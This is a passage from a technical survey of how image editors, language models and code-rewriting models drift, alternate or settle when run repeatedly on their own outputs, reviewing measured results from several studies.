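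To reduce the generator's drift, Libman and colleagues compare the latent before and after each edit. They assume that requested edits make strong, local changes and that drift is weak and widespread, so they undo every change below a threshold. They tested the altered codec and this correction, separately and together, by giving FLUX.2 120 pictures and an instruction to change nothing. They scored the results after ten turns with LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look, with 0 meaning identical.

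| FLUX.2 after ten turns | Ordinary codec | Altered codec |
|---|---|---|
| Generator uncorrected | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Generator corrected | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Fixing the codec alone lowers the distance by 0.06 and correcting the generator alone lowers it by 0.09, but doing both lowers it by 0.25. After fifty turns on another set of pictures, neither change made much difference alone. The ordinary editor scored 0.73, the altered codec 0.71 and the generator correction 0.76, while the two changes together kept the pictures nearly intact. Either problem can ruin a picture if the loop runs long enough. The generator correction also restores parts of the previous latent, including any damage the codec has just done to it. The share of the drift that each part causes therefore can't be given as a single percentage.

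Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, instead looked at which kind of damage each part does. They treat drift under a "change nothing" instruction as a failure to keep a picture as a fixed point. If G is the generator's step on a latent z, and Φ is the same step followed by decoding and encoding, then

Φ(z) − z = [G(z) − z] + [Φ(z) − G(z)]

The first bracket is the generator's error and the second is the codec's. The researchers ran one loop with only the generator and another with only the codec, each for ten rounds. They then split each latent into low frequencies, which carry colour, tone and overall layout, and high frequencies, which carry texture and outlines.

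The generator caused most of the low-frequency drift, while the codec's error was relatively stronger at high frequencies. Removing the codec between rounds preserved much more fine detail but improved colour less. Colours were sometimes steadier with the codec in place, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it partly restrains the generator. In the editors they studied, the generator is therefore the main cause of a spreading colour cast. OpenAI's generator may work differently, so the finding does not establish the cause of GPT-4o's yellow tint.

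Two of Wang and colleagues' claims need qualifying. The first is that the codec's error is stable, but it grows steadily over 25 rounds in the codec-only results for FLUX.2. The second claim is that the same pattern appears in an editor based on Stable Diffusion 3. Libman and colleagues found that the released code for that editor turned every negative output value black, and that it gave the generator latents about 1.5 times too large when it bypassed the codec. Fixing these errors reduced the LPIPS distance after ten turns from 0.88 to 0.48, so the FLUX.2 results are the safer evidence.

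Wang and colleagues also tried a remedy that pulls the average and spread of the low frequencies back towards those of earlier rounds. For FLUX.2 photographs of animals and other creatures, the LPIPS distance after ten turns fell from 0.36 to 0.17, partly because the codec was left out between turns. In a separate comparison by Libman and colleagues, leaving out the codec lowered the distance from 0.41 to 0.34, and the low-frequency correction lowered it further to 0.27. Two closed editors, Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.0 and ByteDance's Seedream 4.0, drifted more than FLUX.2 without the remedy. It helped Qwen Image 2.0 but had little effect on Seedream 4.0.

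### A score that can rise as a picture drifts

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Agent Banana* that areas outside the edit gradually take on the textures and styles the generator tends to produce, because the editor redraws them at every turn. They call this "prior-induced editing drift". Each picture may look realistic even as the background moves further from the original.

Ye and colleagues noticed the problem when a score that should not have improved rose from turn to turn for several editors. The score is calculated by comparing the pictures before and after a turn, finding a threshold that separates large changes from small ones, and taking the PSNR of only the pixels below the threshold, which are treated as background. Ye and colleagues suggest that the background had already moved towards the style the generator tends to produce, so each redrawing changed it less.

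The score measures step-to-step drift, so it can improve while the image moves further from the original. In the blue-channel example, the first pass changes a value of 128 by 2.4 levels and the fifty-first changes it by only 0.18, which would raise the PSNR between consecutive copies by about 22 dB. By then the value is 44 levels from where it started. The score also selects its background pixels because they changed little, so it can leave out the areas with the worst damage.

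This explanation is still a hypothesis. Each of the 96 test sessions had only three turns, too few to show that different pictures approach the same style. To support the claim about a prior, researchers would need to run much longer loops from varied pictures and check whether the backgrounds become more alike and start to resemble what the generator draws unprompted. The different marks that four editors left in *Banana100* fit this explanation, but they would also fit defects unrelated to a learned preference.

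Ye and colleagues' own system cuts out the area to be edited, changes only that piece and blends it back in, so it doesn't redraw the background. Its background score stayed almost constant across the three turns.

### Anchoring to the original

Anchoring means giving each step access to the original or another outside source, so the step does not depend only on the previous output. It can be done during training or while the loop runs, and the two approaches fail in different ways.

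*ACEdit* (Dorfman, Goren and colleagues, 2026) trains a student editor by having it make ten edits in a row, each on its own previous output. This exposes the student to the kind of damage that repeated editing produces in real use. A frozen teacher model receives the clean original and all the instructions so far, combined into one request. Training pushes the student's tenth picture towards what the teacher would produce in a single edit. After training, the student runs without the teacher and receives only the latest picture.

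The researchers trained a version of FLUX.2 on 96 synthetic pictures, then tested it on 252 sequences of ten edits to real photographs. Another AI model rated, from 1 to 5, how well the editor preserved what it was not supposed to change. Training raised this rating from 3.03 to 3.85 and reduced the LPIPS distance between the edited and original backgrounds from 0.351 to 0.254. The rating for following instructions also rose slightly, from 3.31 to 3.38, so the editor did not become more stable by ignoring requests.

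The teacher's inputs make a large difference. When the teacher received only the student's previous picture and the latest instruction, the preservation rating dropped to 2.28, below that of the untrained editor. Preserving a damaged picture also preserves the damage. Giving the student the original as well raised preservation to 4.08 but cut instruction-following to 2.80, because the original does not contain the earlier edits. For example, a stool the student had turned yellow at turn 3 was blue again by turn 6.

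The training also helps less over longer runs. After fifty turns in which Libman and colleagues told the ACEdit editor to change nothing, its pictures had an LPIPS distance of 0.56, compared with 0.70 for the same generator without the training.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ConserveEdit*, leave the editor unchanged and control which changes the loop accepts. Their program first marks the area that an instruction allows the editor to change. After each edit, it pastes only that area onto the existing picture, so everything outside stays identical to the original. It then checks that the edit makes progress on the request, that protected content such as faces and text stays close to the original, and that the picture does not look damaged. If any check fails, the program discards the edit and tries again, for example with a smaller area.

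Here too, the result depends on which image each copy is compared with. In the blue-channel example, a rule that allowed a change of up to 3 levels from the previous copy would accept every pass, even as the value drifted from 128 to 84. The same limit, measured from the original, would accept the first copy, at 125.6, and reject the second, at 123.3. Jiang and colleagues measure from the original, so the total drift allowed does not grow with the number of passes.

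In a test of 1,053 edits with Qwen-Image-Edit, one ordinary edit reduced the PSNR outside the marked area to 12.1 dB, and feeding outputs back in reduced it to 9.9 dB. Part of this damage came from working at a low resolution. On a subset of 160 edits, the PSNR after one edit was 12.2 dB at 512 by 512 pixels and 22.3 dB at 1,024 by 1,024. Pasting a single edit into the original raised the result's similarity to the correct answer from 0.67 to 0.85, the same as the full procedure. However, the unedited pictures scored 0.87, so a picture can score well on this measure with little or no editing.

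The separate tests mattered when software, rather than a person, marked the area. Jiang and colleagues selected 90 edits with a face or text near the area. Pasting alone changed protected content in 48% of cases, compared with 2% for the full procedure. The full procedure completed 53% of the edits without such damage, compared with 23% for a version that combined progress and preservation into one weighted score. That version did worse mostly because it made no edit in 68% of cases. A procedure that uses a single score can reject a good edit for slight damage or accept serious damage in return for progress, and the score does not identify which face or word caused the problem.

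These guarantees have drawbacks. When software marked the area to edit, the program made no change in 41% of the 1,053 edits. Its pasted edits often had visible seams. Libman and colleagues' correction works poorly on changes to the whole picture because these resemble drift. It weakened all six such edits they tried and almost completely undid a change of style.

Repeated edits still need a fixed reference for a picture's pixels, even when outside feedback guides its content. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI critics point out a picture's faults and editors correct them over several rounds. The pictures matched their descriptions better in some respects, but their visual quality consistently declined.

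### Why replaced content stays cleaner

Dorfman and colleagues found that existing editors could maintain visual quality over long sequences of edits when each edit replaced the subject and the background. They attribute this to the editor generating new content instead of preserving old details. *Banana100* shows the same difference between new and preserved content within single pictures. When Nano Banana Pro added fruit to a table one piece at a time, a new piece sometimes looked clean while the background around it grew noisier.

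The colour cast and damage in a detail depend on how many passes it has been through since the generator last drew it from scratch. In a 100-step run, an apple that appears at step 90 has been through only 10 more passes, whereas a table present from the start has been through all 100. If the generator redrew a blue object every five passes, starting from 128 each time, the blue-channel rule would never shift it more than 11 levels from that value. If the generator had to preserve the object throughout the run, the same rule would take it almost to 80.

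Redrawing a picture preserves its quality but makes it less faithful to the original. *Banana100* includes a trick popular with users, in which the editor reduces a picture to simple patches of colour and an outline, then builds a new photograph from them. The results were free of noise, but the content soon changed. In loops that turn each picture into a written description and back, the generator redraws everything in every round. The pictures can stay crisp for a hundred rounds while their subject changes from a politician to a room with red sofas.

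## Repeated paraphrase and translation of text

Researchers can run the same model on text with different instructions, such as to polish, paraphrase or contradict a sentence, or at different temperatures, and compare where the runs end. A text's wording, style and factual content can settle at different times. A loop may change a sentence's meaning on the first pass and end up repeating one version forever, or it may keep rewording the same facts.

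### Why paraphrases alternate

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. The paraphrases soon began to alternate, so that each one resembled the version from two rounds earlier more than the version it paraphrased. In one run, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9.

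To measure this, they used edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another, scaled by length to run from 0 to 1. If Tᵢ is the text after round i, d is the edit distance and M is the number of rounds, the degree of 2-periodicity is

τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) Σᵢ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

where the sum runs from i = 3 to M. A value of 1 means that every text is identical to the one two rounds earlier. On English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A high τ doesn't prove alternation, because a loop that had stopped changing would also score 1. The better evidence is that neighbouring paraphrases differed more than paraphrases two rounds apart.

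A paraphrase has to differ from its input, so a model that follows the instruction to paraphrase has no fixed point, and its shortest possible cycle has two sentences. Wang and colleagues explain that the model returns to the earlier sentence because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. After the first round, A is also the model's own wording, which makes it a likely choice.

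They tested this with perplexity, which is 1 when a model gives every token a probability of 1 and rises as those probabilities fall. The perplexity of each paraphrase given the previous text fell over the rounds. The perplexity of the previous text given the paraphrase started high, because a person's original sentence is hard to predict from a paraphrase of it. It then fell until the two perplexities were about equal.

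If the instruction sets the length of the cycle, changing the instruction should change the length. When Wang and colleagues gave the models the last two texts and required a paraphrase that differed from both, the loop repeated every three rounds. This is some of the clearest evidence for the procedure view, since one change to the rule produced a different kind of end state.

Polishing a text, clarifying it, making it more formal, and translating it back and forth also gave values of τ between 0.65 and 0.87. A loop between English and Chinese switches language at every step whatever the model does, so the relevant result for translation is that the English text came back nearly unchanged. It was therefore close to a fixed point of the round trip.

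### What weakens the cycle

Wang and colleagues tried several ways of disturbing the loop on paragraphs. In some runs they edited 5% of the text after every round.

| Change to the loop | τ before | τ after |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that demands varied grammar and syntax | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words at random | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words | 0.77 | 0.62 |

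Synonyms made little difference, probably because the models were mostly exchanging synonyms already. Even with the demanding prompt, texts two rounds apart had an average edit distance of 0.33, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase.

Neither choosing at random among four prompts nor switching among four models stopped the alternation. Llama 3 8B also gave steadily lower perplexity to paraphrases written by other models. Wang and colleagues conclude that different models favour similar wordings, which would fit the prior view if the models learned those preferences from similar training text. However, perplexity would also fall if neighbouring paraphrases became more alike, since a near-copy is easy to predict.

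Raising the temperature made the paraphrases more varied, but the alternation continued until the text turned into nonsense. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the standard procedure generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable one, which removed much of the randomness that a higher temperature adds. Picking a candidate at random instead weakened the alternation with little loss of meaning. Picking the least probable candidate also weakened it, but lost more of the meaning.

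### How sampling affects exact repetition

Geng and colleagues looked for sentences that repeated character for character. They took the first sentences of 450 documents, split equally among book summaries, film scripts and BBC news, and had four models rephrase each one 50 times. With greedy decoding, most chains reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few steps, while sampling at temperature 0.7 produced many more distinct sentences.

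The effect of sampling depended on the model. Qwen2.5 7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue" under both greedy decoding and sampling. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B never returned to the original sentence and alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". Under sampling, it kept adding material. By round 50 its sentence had grown from five words to 36 and described the prologue as "offering essential background information" and "laying a solid foundation". The prompt told both models to preserve the meaning, so the difference between these end states comes from the models.

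A loop can stay close to a cycle but rarely repeat itself exactly. In Wang and colleagues' paragraph runs with the ordinary prompt, perplexity ended at about 1.19. At that level, a given 20-token sentence has about a 3% chance (1.19⁻²⁰) of coming out word for word. Exact repeats are more common when the loop keeps the most probable of ten candidates than with plain sampling, which produces close variants.

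Longer sentences have more possible variants. A sentence with three words that each have one good synonym can take eight forms, and one with ten such words can take 1,024. For GPT-4o-mini with sampling, each extra word in a seed sentence from a book summary was associated with about one more distinct sentence over 50 rounds (correlation 0.64). The correlation was only 0.23 for film scripts. It was slightly negative for Llama's chains from film scripts under greedy decoding, so length does not reliably predict the number of distinct sentences for every model and kind of text.

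Whole paragraphs almost never recurred exactly in 50 rounds, although their sentences often did. The sentence "Suddenly, the ghost appears" appeared 41 times in one set of runs. If each of ten sentences independently had an even chance of matching its earlier form, the whole paragraph would match about once in a thousand rounds. A test that compares only whole documents can therefore miss a lot of repetition.

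Alternating prompts gave GPT-4o-mini's chains more variety, but some sentences still recurred. The same happened when Geng and colleagues alternated GPT-4o-mini with the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The sampled chains had not settled after 500 rounds. Chains from book summaries had produced an average of 24 distinct sentences after 50 rounds and 106 after 500, or about nine new sentences per 50 rounds after the first 50. Geng and colleagues fitted a Markov chain to the most frequent sentences in the first half of each run and calculated its stationary distribution. About ten sentences accounted for 62% to 74% of the probability. But this distribution predicted the second half of the run slightly worse than the sentence frequencies from the first half did. The frequencies in such a run are therefore poor evidence of a prior, because Griffiths and Kalish's theorem is about the stationary distribution,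 which these chains had not reached.

### Instructions that let a loop stop, or keep it moving

When a model is asked to improve a text rather than paraphrase it, the best response may be to leave the text unchanged. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, tested such an instruction by having GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each. They told the model to make the writing clearer and more concise, keep every claim and number, and leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal.

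At temperature 0, every abstract came back unchanged at least once, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 94% did, after an average of 4.7 rounds. One unchanged round is not enough to establish a fixed point when the loop is random, though Wu and colleagues call these cases exact fixed points. In the last round, 44% of the abstracts changed again at the default temperature, and 8% did at temperature 0.

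The average edit at the default temperature closely followed

Δ(t) ≈ 0.0585 e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

where Δ(t) is the edit distance between one version and the next. Each round leaves about 40% of the previous edit, apart from a constant 0.7% of small changes that never dies away. Wu and colleagues interpret this as movement towards a style that the model prefers. But the edits from this formula add up to only about 17% over ten rounds, so the average abstract can't have moved much further than that from what its authors wrote. Each abstract stopped near its own starting point, whereas a shared attractor would have brought different abstracts together. This result mainly reflects an instruction that discourages change. A test of the same model and abstracts with a prompt to rephrase would show how much.

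The abstracts seem to have kept their meaning. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the versions of ten of the abstracts, rated the final version best every time, and gave it full marks for technical accuracy. This is a small check with only one AI judge, but it suggests that a few rounds of cautious editing do little harm.

At the other extreme, an instruction can keep the text changing. Tacheny ran two 50-step loops on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at temperature 0.8, both starting from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations". The first loop's prompt was to make the sentence slightly more natural. Consecutive sentences had similarities of about 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. The second loop's prompt was to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea "in an abstract way". Similarity between consecutive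 sentences was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2.

Repeated negation does not alternate between a claim and its denial here, even though denying a denial would normally restore the original claim. The prompt specifies something abstract, so each step has many possible answers and discards detail. The negation is therefore not reversible in the way a paraphrase is.

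Tacheny found no cluster of states in the negating loop and classified it as exploratory. However, the method for finding clusters requires neighbouring sentences to have a similarity of at least 0.8, so it would also have missed a perfect alternation between a claim and its opposite. Comparing each sentence with the one before last, as Wang and colleagues did, would show whether the loop alternated in this way. The contrast between the prompts is convincing, but Tacheny used only one starting sentence, so the range of possible behaviour is still unclear.

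### Measuring where a style settles

A text's style can settle while its words keep changing. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts. In each chain, the model rephrased the text it received, wrote a new one inspired by it, or continued it. Each step passed only its output to the next. The researchers tracked toxicity, positivity, length in characters, and difficulty, which they estimated as the years of schooling a reader would need.

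To find out where each property was heading, they fitted a straight line to its values at the start and end of the chains:

final value = I + s × initial value

If another 50 steps follow the same line, with intercept I and a slope s between −1 and 1, the property moves closer to the value L that the line leaves unchanged. Solving L = I + sL gives L = I/(1 − s). Perez and colleagues call L the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength.

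Suppose, for example, that the fitted line for difficulty is

final difficulty = 9 + 0.4 × initial difficulty

The fixed point is at 9/0.6 = 15 years of schooling, and the strength of the pull toward it is 0.6. After 50 steps, a text that starts at 5 reaches 11, and one that starts at 20 reaches 17. After another 50 steps, they would be at 13.4 and 15.8. If the pull is equally strong at every step, each step removes only 1.8% of the distance to 15, so the easier text gains about 0.2 years in its first rewrite, which a reader would hardly notice.

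The method summarises a set of chains in two numbers, which can mislead. A strength of 1 means that a text's initial value no longer predicts its final value, but the final texts may still differ widely. With two Llama 3 models, the final positivity values formed two separate groups. If half the texts ended at 0.9 and half at −0.7, whatever their initial values, the method would place the attractor at 0.1, where there might be no texts.

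Looser instructions led to stronger attractors, with the strongest effect from continuing a text and the weakest from rephrasing it. This fits the prior view, since a step that preserves less of its input leaves more for the model to supply. Raising the temperature of Llama 3 8B also strengthened the attractors for rephrasing and taking inspiration, but not for continuing.

The attractors' positions fit that view less well. In the theorem, passing on less information makes a chain converge faster but doesn't change where it converges. In these experiments, chains that continued a text or took inspiration from it settled at a higher positivity than chains that rephrased it, so the instruction affected where chains settled as well as how fast. The end states could still reflect a prior in Griffiths and Kalish's broad sense, which includes the prompt.

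The changes also depended on the model. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and longer with Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini. Comparing models on single outputs could be misleading. In one comparison, Mistral 7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but by the ninth step Llama's were much less toxic.

Toxicity fell quickly to nearly zero in most chains and had the strongest attractors of the four properties. Perez and colleagues compared the assistant versions of two models with the versions before post-training and found the toxicity attractors in nearly the same place. Post-training, which discourages toxic replies, mainly strengthened the pull towards them. It moved the attractors for length and difficulty more, making the end states shorter and harder to read. Toxicity may have fallen partly because toxic language is rare, so most changes to a toxic text will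 make it more ordinary.

Perez and colleagues define an attractor only by this calculation and avoid saying that models have priors. This is sensible because the regression measures how a property changes but does not show whether training data, post-training or the prompt caused the change.

### Facts lost in translation

A text can settle into a consistent style after losing most of its content. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran chains of 100 messages with Gemini 3 Flash. Texts with different tones became alike, and a news story kept about nine of its 26 tracked details.

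A text's wording can become stable after information has already been lost. In one of Geng and colleagues' translation loops, "Elizabeth reads through Darcy's letter with a mixture of emotions" became "Elizabeth read Darcy's letter with a mix of emotions" after one round of translation into French and back. That round lost the present tense, and nothing in the loop could restore it. Over the next 18 rounds, the English changed only between "mix" and "mixture".

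In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of loss on a larger scale. They had a model translate English texts of 100 to 200 words, taken from book summaries, film scripts and news, into another language and back 100 times. After every round, a program split the new English version into single claims, and another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked them against the original. The score is the share of claims that the original supports.

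| Language between English versions | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

The figures are average changes in the score for news articles. They are useful for ranking the languages, but they can't be steady losses per round, because 100 losses of 0.038 would exceed the whole scale. Thai lost the most with both models and all three kinds of text.

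One of the Thai chains began with a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. By round 10, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. By round 50, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation, and the story included an explosion. At round 100, the explosion remained, but a small car received the money. The figure of 50,000 remained throughout, but the currency changed and it no longer referred to the value of a car, so a check for names and figures alone would have overestimated how much of the story was left.

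Using more languages per round sped up the loss. With French and Thai in the same round, and two models taking turns at random, the average score was 0.063 after ten rounds. With Chinese and German added, it was 0.054. Both chains scored 0.04 by round 100. Part of the difference in speed comes from counting by rounds, since a round with four foreign languages takes five translations and a round with two takes three. The equal final scores do not show that the chains reached the same end state.

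Mixing models had no consistent effect. With French, a chain that chose between Llama and Mistral at random did slightly worse than either alone. With Thai, it did better than Mistral but worse than Llama. Adding Gemma 2 9B to the chain with French and Thai slowed the loss, and the average score after ten rounds was 0.075.

Mohamed and colleagues had Llama repeatedly translate 30 news articles into French and back at five temperatures, and found that lower temperatures preserved more of the original. At a temperature of 1, the score kept falling. At a temperature near zero, it fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, although the researchers describe distortion as unavoidable. A prompt that explicitly forbade adding, omitting or changing details also preserved more than the standard prompt, which already asked for all the original meaning.

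In a separate test, the same models rephrased English articles without translating them. The wording quickly moved away from the original, while facts disappeared more gradually and were still disappearing at round 100. A measure based on matching words would have exaggerated the early loss of information and missed the later loss.

Mohamed and colleagues suggest that Thai does badly because the models saw little of it in training. Its grammar and script also differ greatly from those of English, and their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Tests on newer models favour the training explanation. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) had models take 200 English texts once through four languages in a row and back into English. An AI judge passed a text if it had few serious errors. On a chain of Chinese,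 Thai, Vietnamese and Tagalog, 92.5% of Gemma 4 31B's texts passed, compared with 28% of Qwen3 30B's. Both models translated through the same languages, so differences in grammar and script cannot explain the gap.

The newer models still do poorly on languages with the least training text. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in the test, passed 97% of texts on chains of widely used languages, but only 40% on a chain that included Quechua and Guarani, where Gemma 4 31B passed 4%. Across all the languages, slang and other informal writing had the lowest pass rate, averaging 31% over all the models.

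Skorobogat and colleagues ran each chain only once, so their results do not show where a loop would end. If 3% of the remaining texts failed on every pass, half would have failed after 23 passes. The true share could be much lower, because after the first pass the model is translating its own English, which may be easier to translate than a person's.

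## Repeated rewriting of computer code

A paraphrase loop may settle because of what the model has learned, or because any rewriting rule settles if it runs on its own output for long enough. These explanations are hard to separate in text, because a rule that has learned nothing about language cannot paraphrase a sentence. Code makes it possible to compare learned and unlearned rules, because a computer can check whether two programs are identical, and genetic programming, which searches for useful programs by changing them at random and keeping the best, provides a rewriting rule that involves no learning.

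Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, compared the two kinds of rewriting on programs that steer an agent around a grid. Their language has only 17 words, for actions, directions, things the agent can sense, logic and control. Here is one program, followed by its skeleton:

```
WHILE(IS_EMPTY(FORWARD),
      PROGN(MOVE_FORWARD, IF(IS_HAZARD(LEFT), TURN_RIGHT, NO_OP)))

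WHILE(PRED(DIR),
      PROGN(ACTION, IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)))
```

Under this program, the agent moves forward while the square ahead is empty. After each move, it turns right if there is a hazard on its left. The program's skeleton keeps the control structure and replaces every other word with its type, so changing TURN_RIGHT to TURN_LEFT gives a new program with the same skeleton.

At each step, the model received the rules of the language, the current program and a one-line instruction to change it. If the result was invalid, the model had to correct it. Every valid program became the next input, regardless of how well it would have steered the agent. Each chain ran for 300 accepted changes at temperature 1. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ran 150 chains, one for each combination of 50 instructions and three starting programs. Another 150 chains used a classical operator, which picks a random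 point in the program and replaces everything nested inside it with a randomly generated piece.

The model visited fewer than 20 skeletons in 87% of its chains, so over 93% of the changes in those chains led back to a skeleton already visited. More than half of all the model's chains visited seven or fewer. The classical chains averaged about 270 different programs and 143 skeletons.

Gurkan and colleagues then ran 30 more chains with each of four instructions, all from the medium-sized program.

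| Instruction or operator | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |
| Classical operator (all three starting programs) | about 270 | 143 |

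With the exploratory instruction, the model produced about as wide a range of programs as the classical operator. In the larger set of 150 chains, 20 visited at least 20 skeletons, and 15 of those came from the five instructions that asked for creative, exploratory or structural changes. Nineteen of the 50 instructions asked for small or gradual changes. Much of the repetition may therefore come from the model following its instructions. But four of the five instructions that asked for creative, exploratory or structural changes still produced only 23 to 85 skeletons per chain, well below the classical average, so the instructions probably don't explain all of the repetition.

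Many of the chains fell into short cycles. In one, the model alternated between two programs for most of the 300 steps, much as paraphrase loops alternate between two sentences. Since the model was sampling, an alternation has an even chance of lasting 150 steps only if each switch has a probability of about 99.5%. Other chains stayed near one program for dozens of steps, then jumped to a quite different one and got stuck again.

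### What a fairer control would be

The classical chains show that repeated rewriting does not have to settle, and that the language is large enough for 300 steps of exploration. They do not establish that learning makes the model's chains settle, because the classical operator also makes larger changes than the model does and can replace half a program in one step. Even so, the classical operator returned to a known skeleton in just over half of its steps.

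A rule that only swaps one word for another of the same type, chosen at random, would never change the program's skeleton, so a low skeleton count can result from small steps alone. The number of different programs is more informative. The example program has seven words that such a rule could swap, which gives 9,216 programs with the same skeleton. A random swap has only about a 5% chance of undoing the previous one, so most of the 300 steps would produce a new program. When Gemini was told to apply a small mutation to the medium program, over 80% of its steps led back to an exact program it had already produced. This suggests that Gemini favors certain programs.

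From the large starting program, however, the same instruction produced 224 different programs with only three skeletons, which is much closer to what random word swaps would produce. Over all 50 instructions, chains from the small, medium and large programs averaged 47, 49 and 146 different programs. This threefold difference seems important, though Gurkan and colleagues call the effect of starting size modest. A long program has more words to swap, so a chain can keep changing them without repeating itself. The small program was the single command MOVE_FORWARD, which helps explain why five of the cautious instructions produced exactly four programs from it.

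A fairer control would make random changes that match the model's at each step, both in size and in whether they alter the program's structure or only a word. Any repetition in the model's chains beyond that in the random chains would then reflect the model's preferences. The comparison should also include a richer language, since Gurkan and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to languages that models have seen far more of in training.

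Their counts also do not show whether chains from different starting programs reach the same skeletons. A chain that visits 1.7 skeletons has barely left its starting structure, so it is not moving towards a shared attractor.

The comparison between models is better evidence that the model matters, because all of them had the same instructions and starting program. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and one skeleton in 300 steps. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs, the maximum possible counting the starting one, and 225 skeletons. It kept exploring even under the instruction that had held Gemini to the fewest skeletons. Both models that Gurkan and colleagues tested with and without reasoning produced more varied results with it. GPT-5 Mini's results show that a trained model need not get stuck, but they do not prove that it explores better than random changes,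 because there was only one run for each model and instruction, and the limit on nesting applied only to the classical operator.

Repeated rewriting can also converge without a learned model. A code formatter applies fixed rules for spacing and line breaks, and its designers usually intend a second pass to change nothing. Whether a loop converges depends on how much each pass changes its input and how strongly its rule favours some outputs over others.

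### Repeated refactoring

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 refactor 230 Java files for readability five times in a row at temperature 0. The files came from a public teaching collection and already followed good practice. The researchers also made two altered versions of each file, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments. The table gives the average percentage of lines unchanged in each round.

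| Round | Original files | Meaningless names | No comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 31% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 65% | 71% |
| 3 | 86% | 80% | 82% |
| 4 | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| 5 | 92% | 90% | 89% |

The first round changed more than half of the lines in code that needed little or no work. Over five rounds, the number of code lines grew by about a quarter and methods (named blocks of code) roughly doubled in number, while comments within the code almost disappeared. Results were similar for 17 files from projects created after the model's training data ended, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the pattern.

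Peitek and colleagues conclude that the model has an internal idea of an optimally readable program and moves different versions towards it. The changes clearly slow down, but the evidence that the versions converge is weaker. The original files and those without comments became less alike, with their similarity falling from 0.98 to about 0.87. The similarity of the other two pairs rose only from 0.85 to about 0.87. This score also ignores lines that the model inserted or deleted. All three versions ended with about the same number of code lines and methods, but they also started with the same number, since they differed only in names and comments. A better test would start from separately written programs that solve the same problem.

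Whether the loop settled depended on the instruction. When the prompt emphasised naming, the model kept renaming things in about 20% of the lines of the original files, even in later rounds, while the structure of the code barely changed. Peitek and colleagues suggest that several names are about equally good and that the model, which sees only the latest version, returns to familiar ones. When the prompt emphasised comments, the changes to the original files became smaller and smaller. In the altered files, some versions were more similar to those from two rounds earlier than to adjacent versions.

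The code mostly kept working. Peitek and colleagues could run existing tests on 154 of the files. The model had not seen these tests, and the share that passed fell by less than one percentage point per round. Most failures were in unusual cases such as empty input, and later rounds occasionally fixed them.

### Repeated requests to improve code

The blog post *write better code* (2025) describes giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a vaguer goal than "more readable". Claude first wrote a program to take a million random numbers and find the difference between the smallest and the largest whose digits add up to 30. It was then told four times to "write better code". The four rewrites ran 2.7, 5.1, 4.1 and 100 times as fast as the original. The second needed repairs before it would run, and the fourth added performance monitoring and an elaborate results display that nobody had requested.

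A more specific prompt produced a program 59 times as fast as the original at the first attempt. When asked to optimise it again, the model made it slower and introduced an incorrect way of adding digits. This was one informal task, and the model could see the whole conversation, but it shows that speed, size and correctness can move in different directions. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) found the same pattern in a more systematic study. Under vague prompts, code grew more than fortyfold with a Claude model and 34-fold with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, while the underlying approach hardly changed. If the models had not found a correct solution within three or four turns, further vague requests rarely helped.

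The instruction also affects how code grows. GPT-5.1 divided programs into more methods when the goal was readability. But *SlopCodeBench* (2026) found that agents extending their own code to meet new requirements tend to pack new logic into existing functions.

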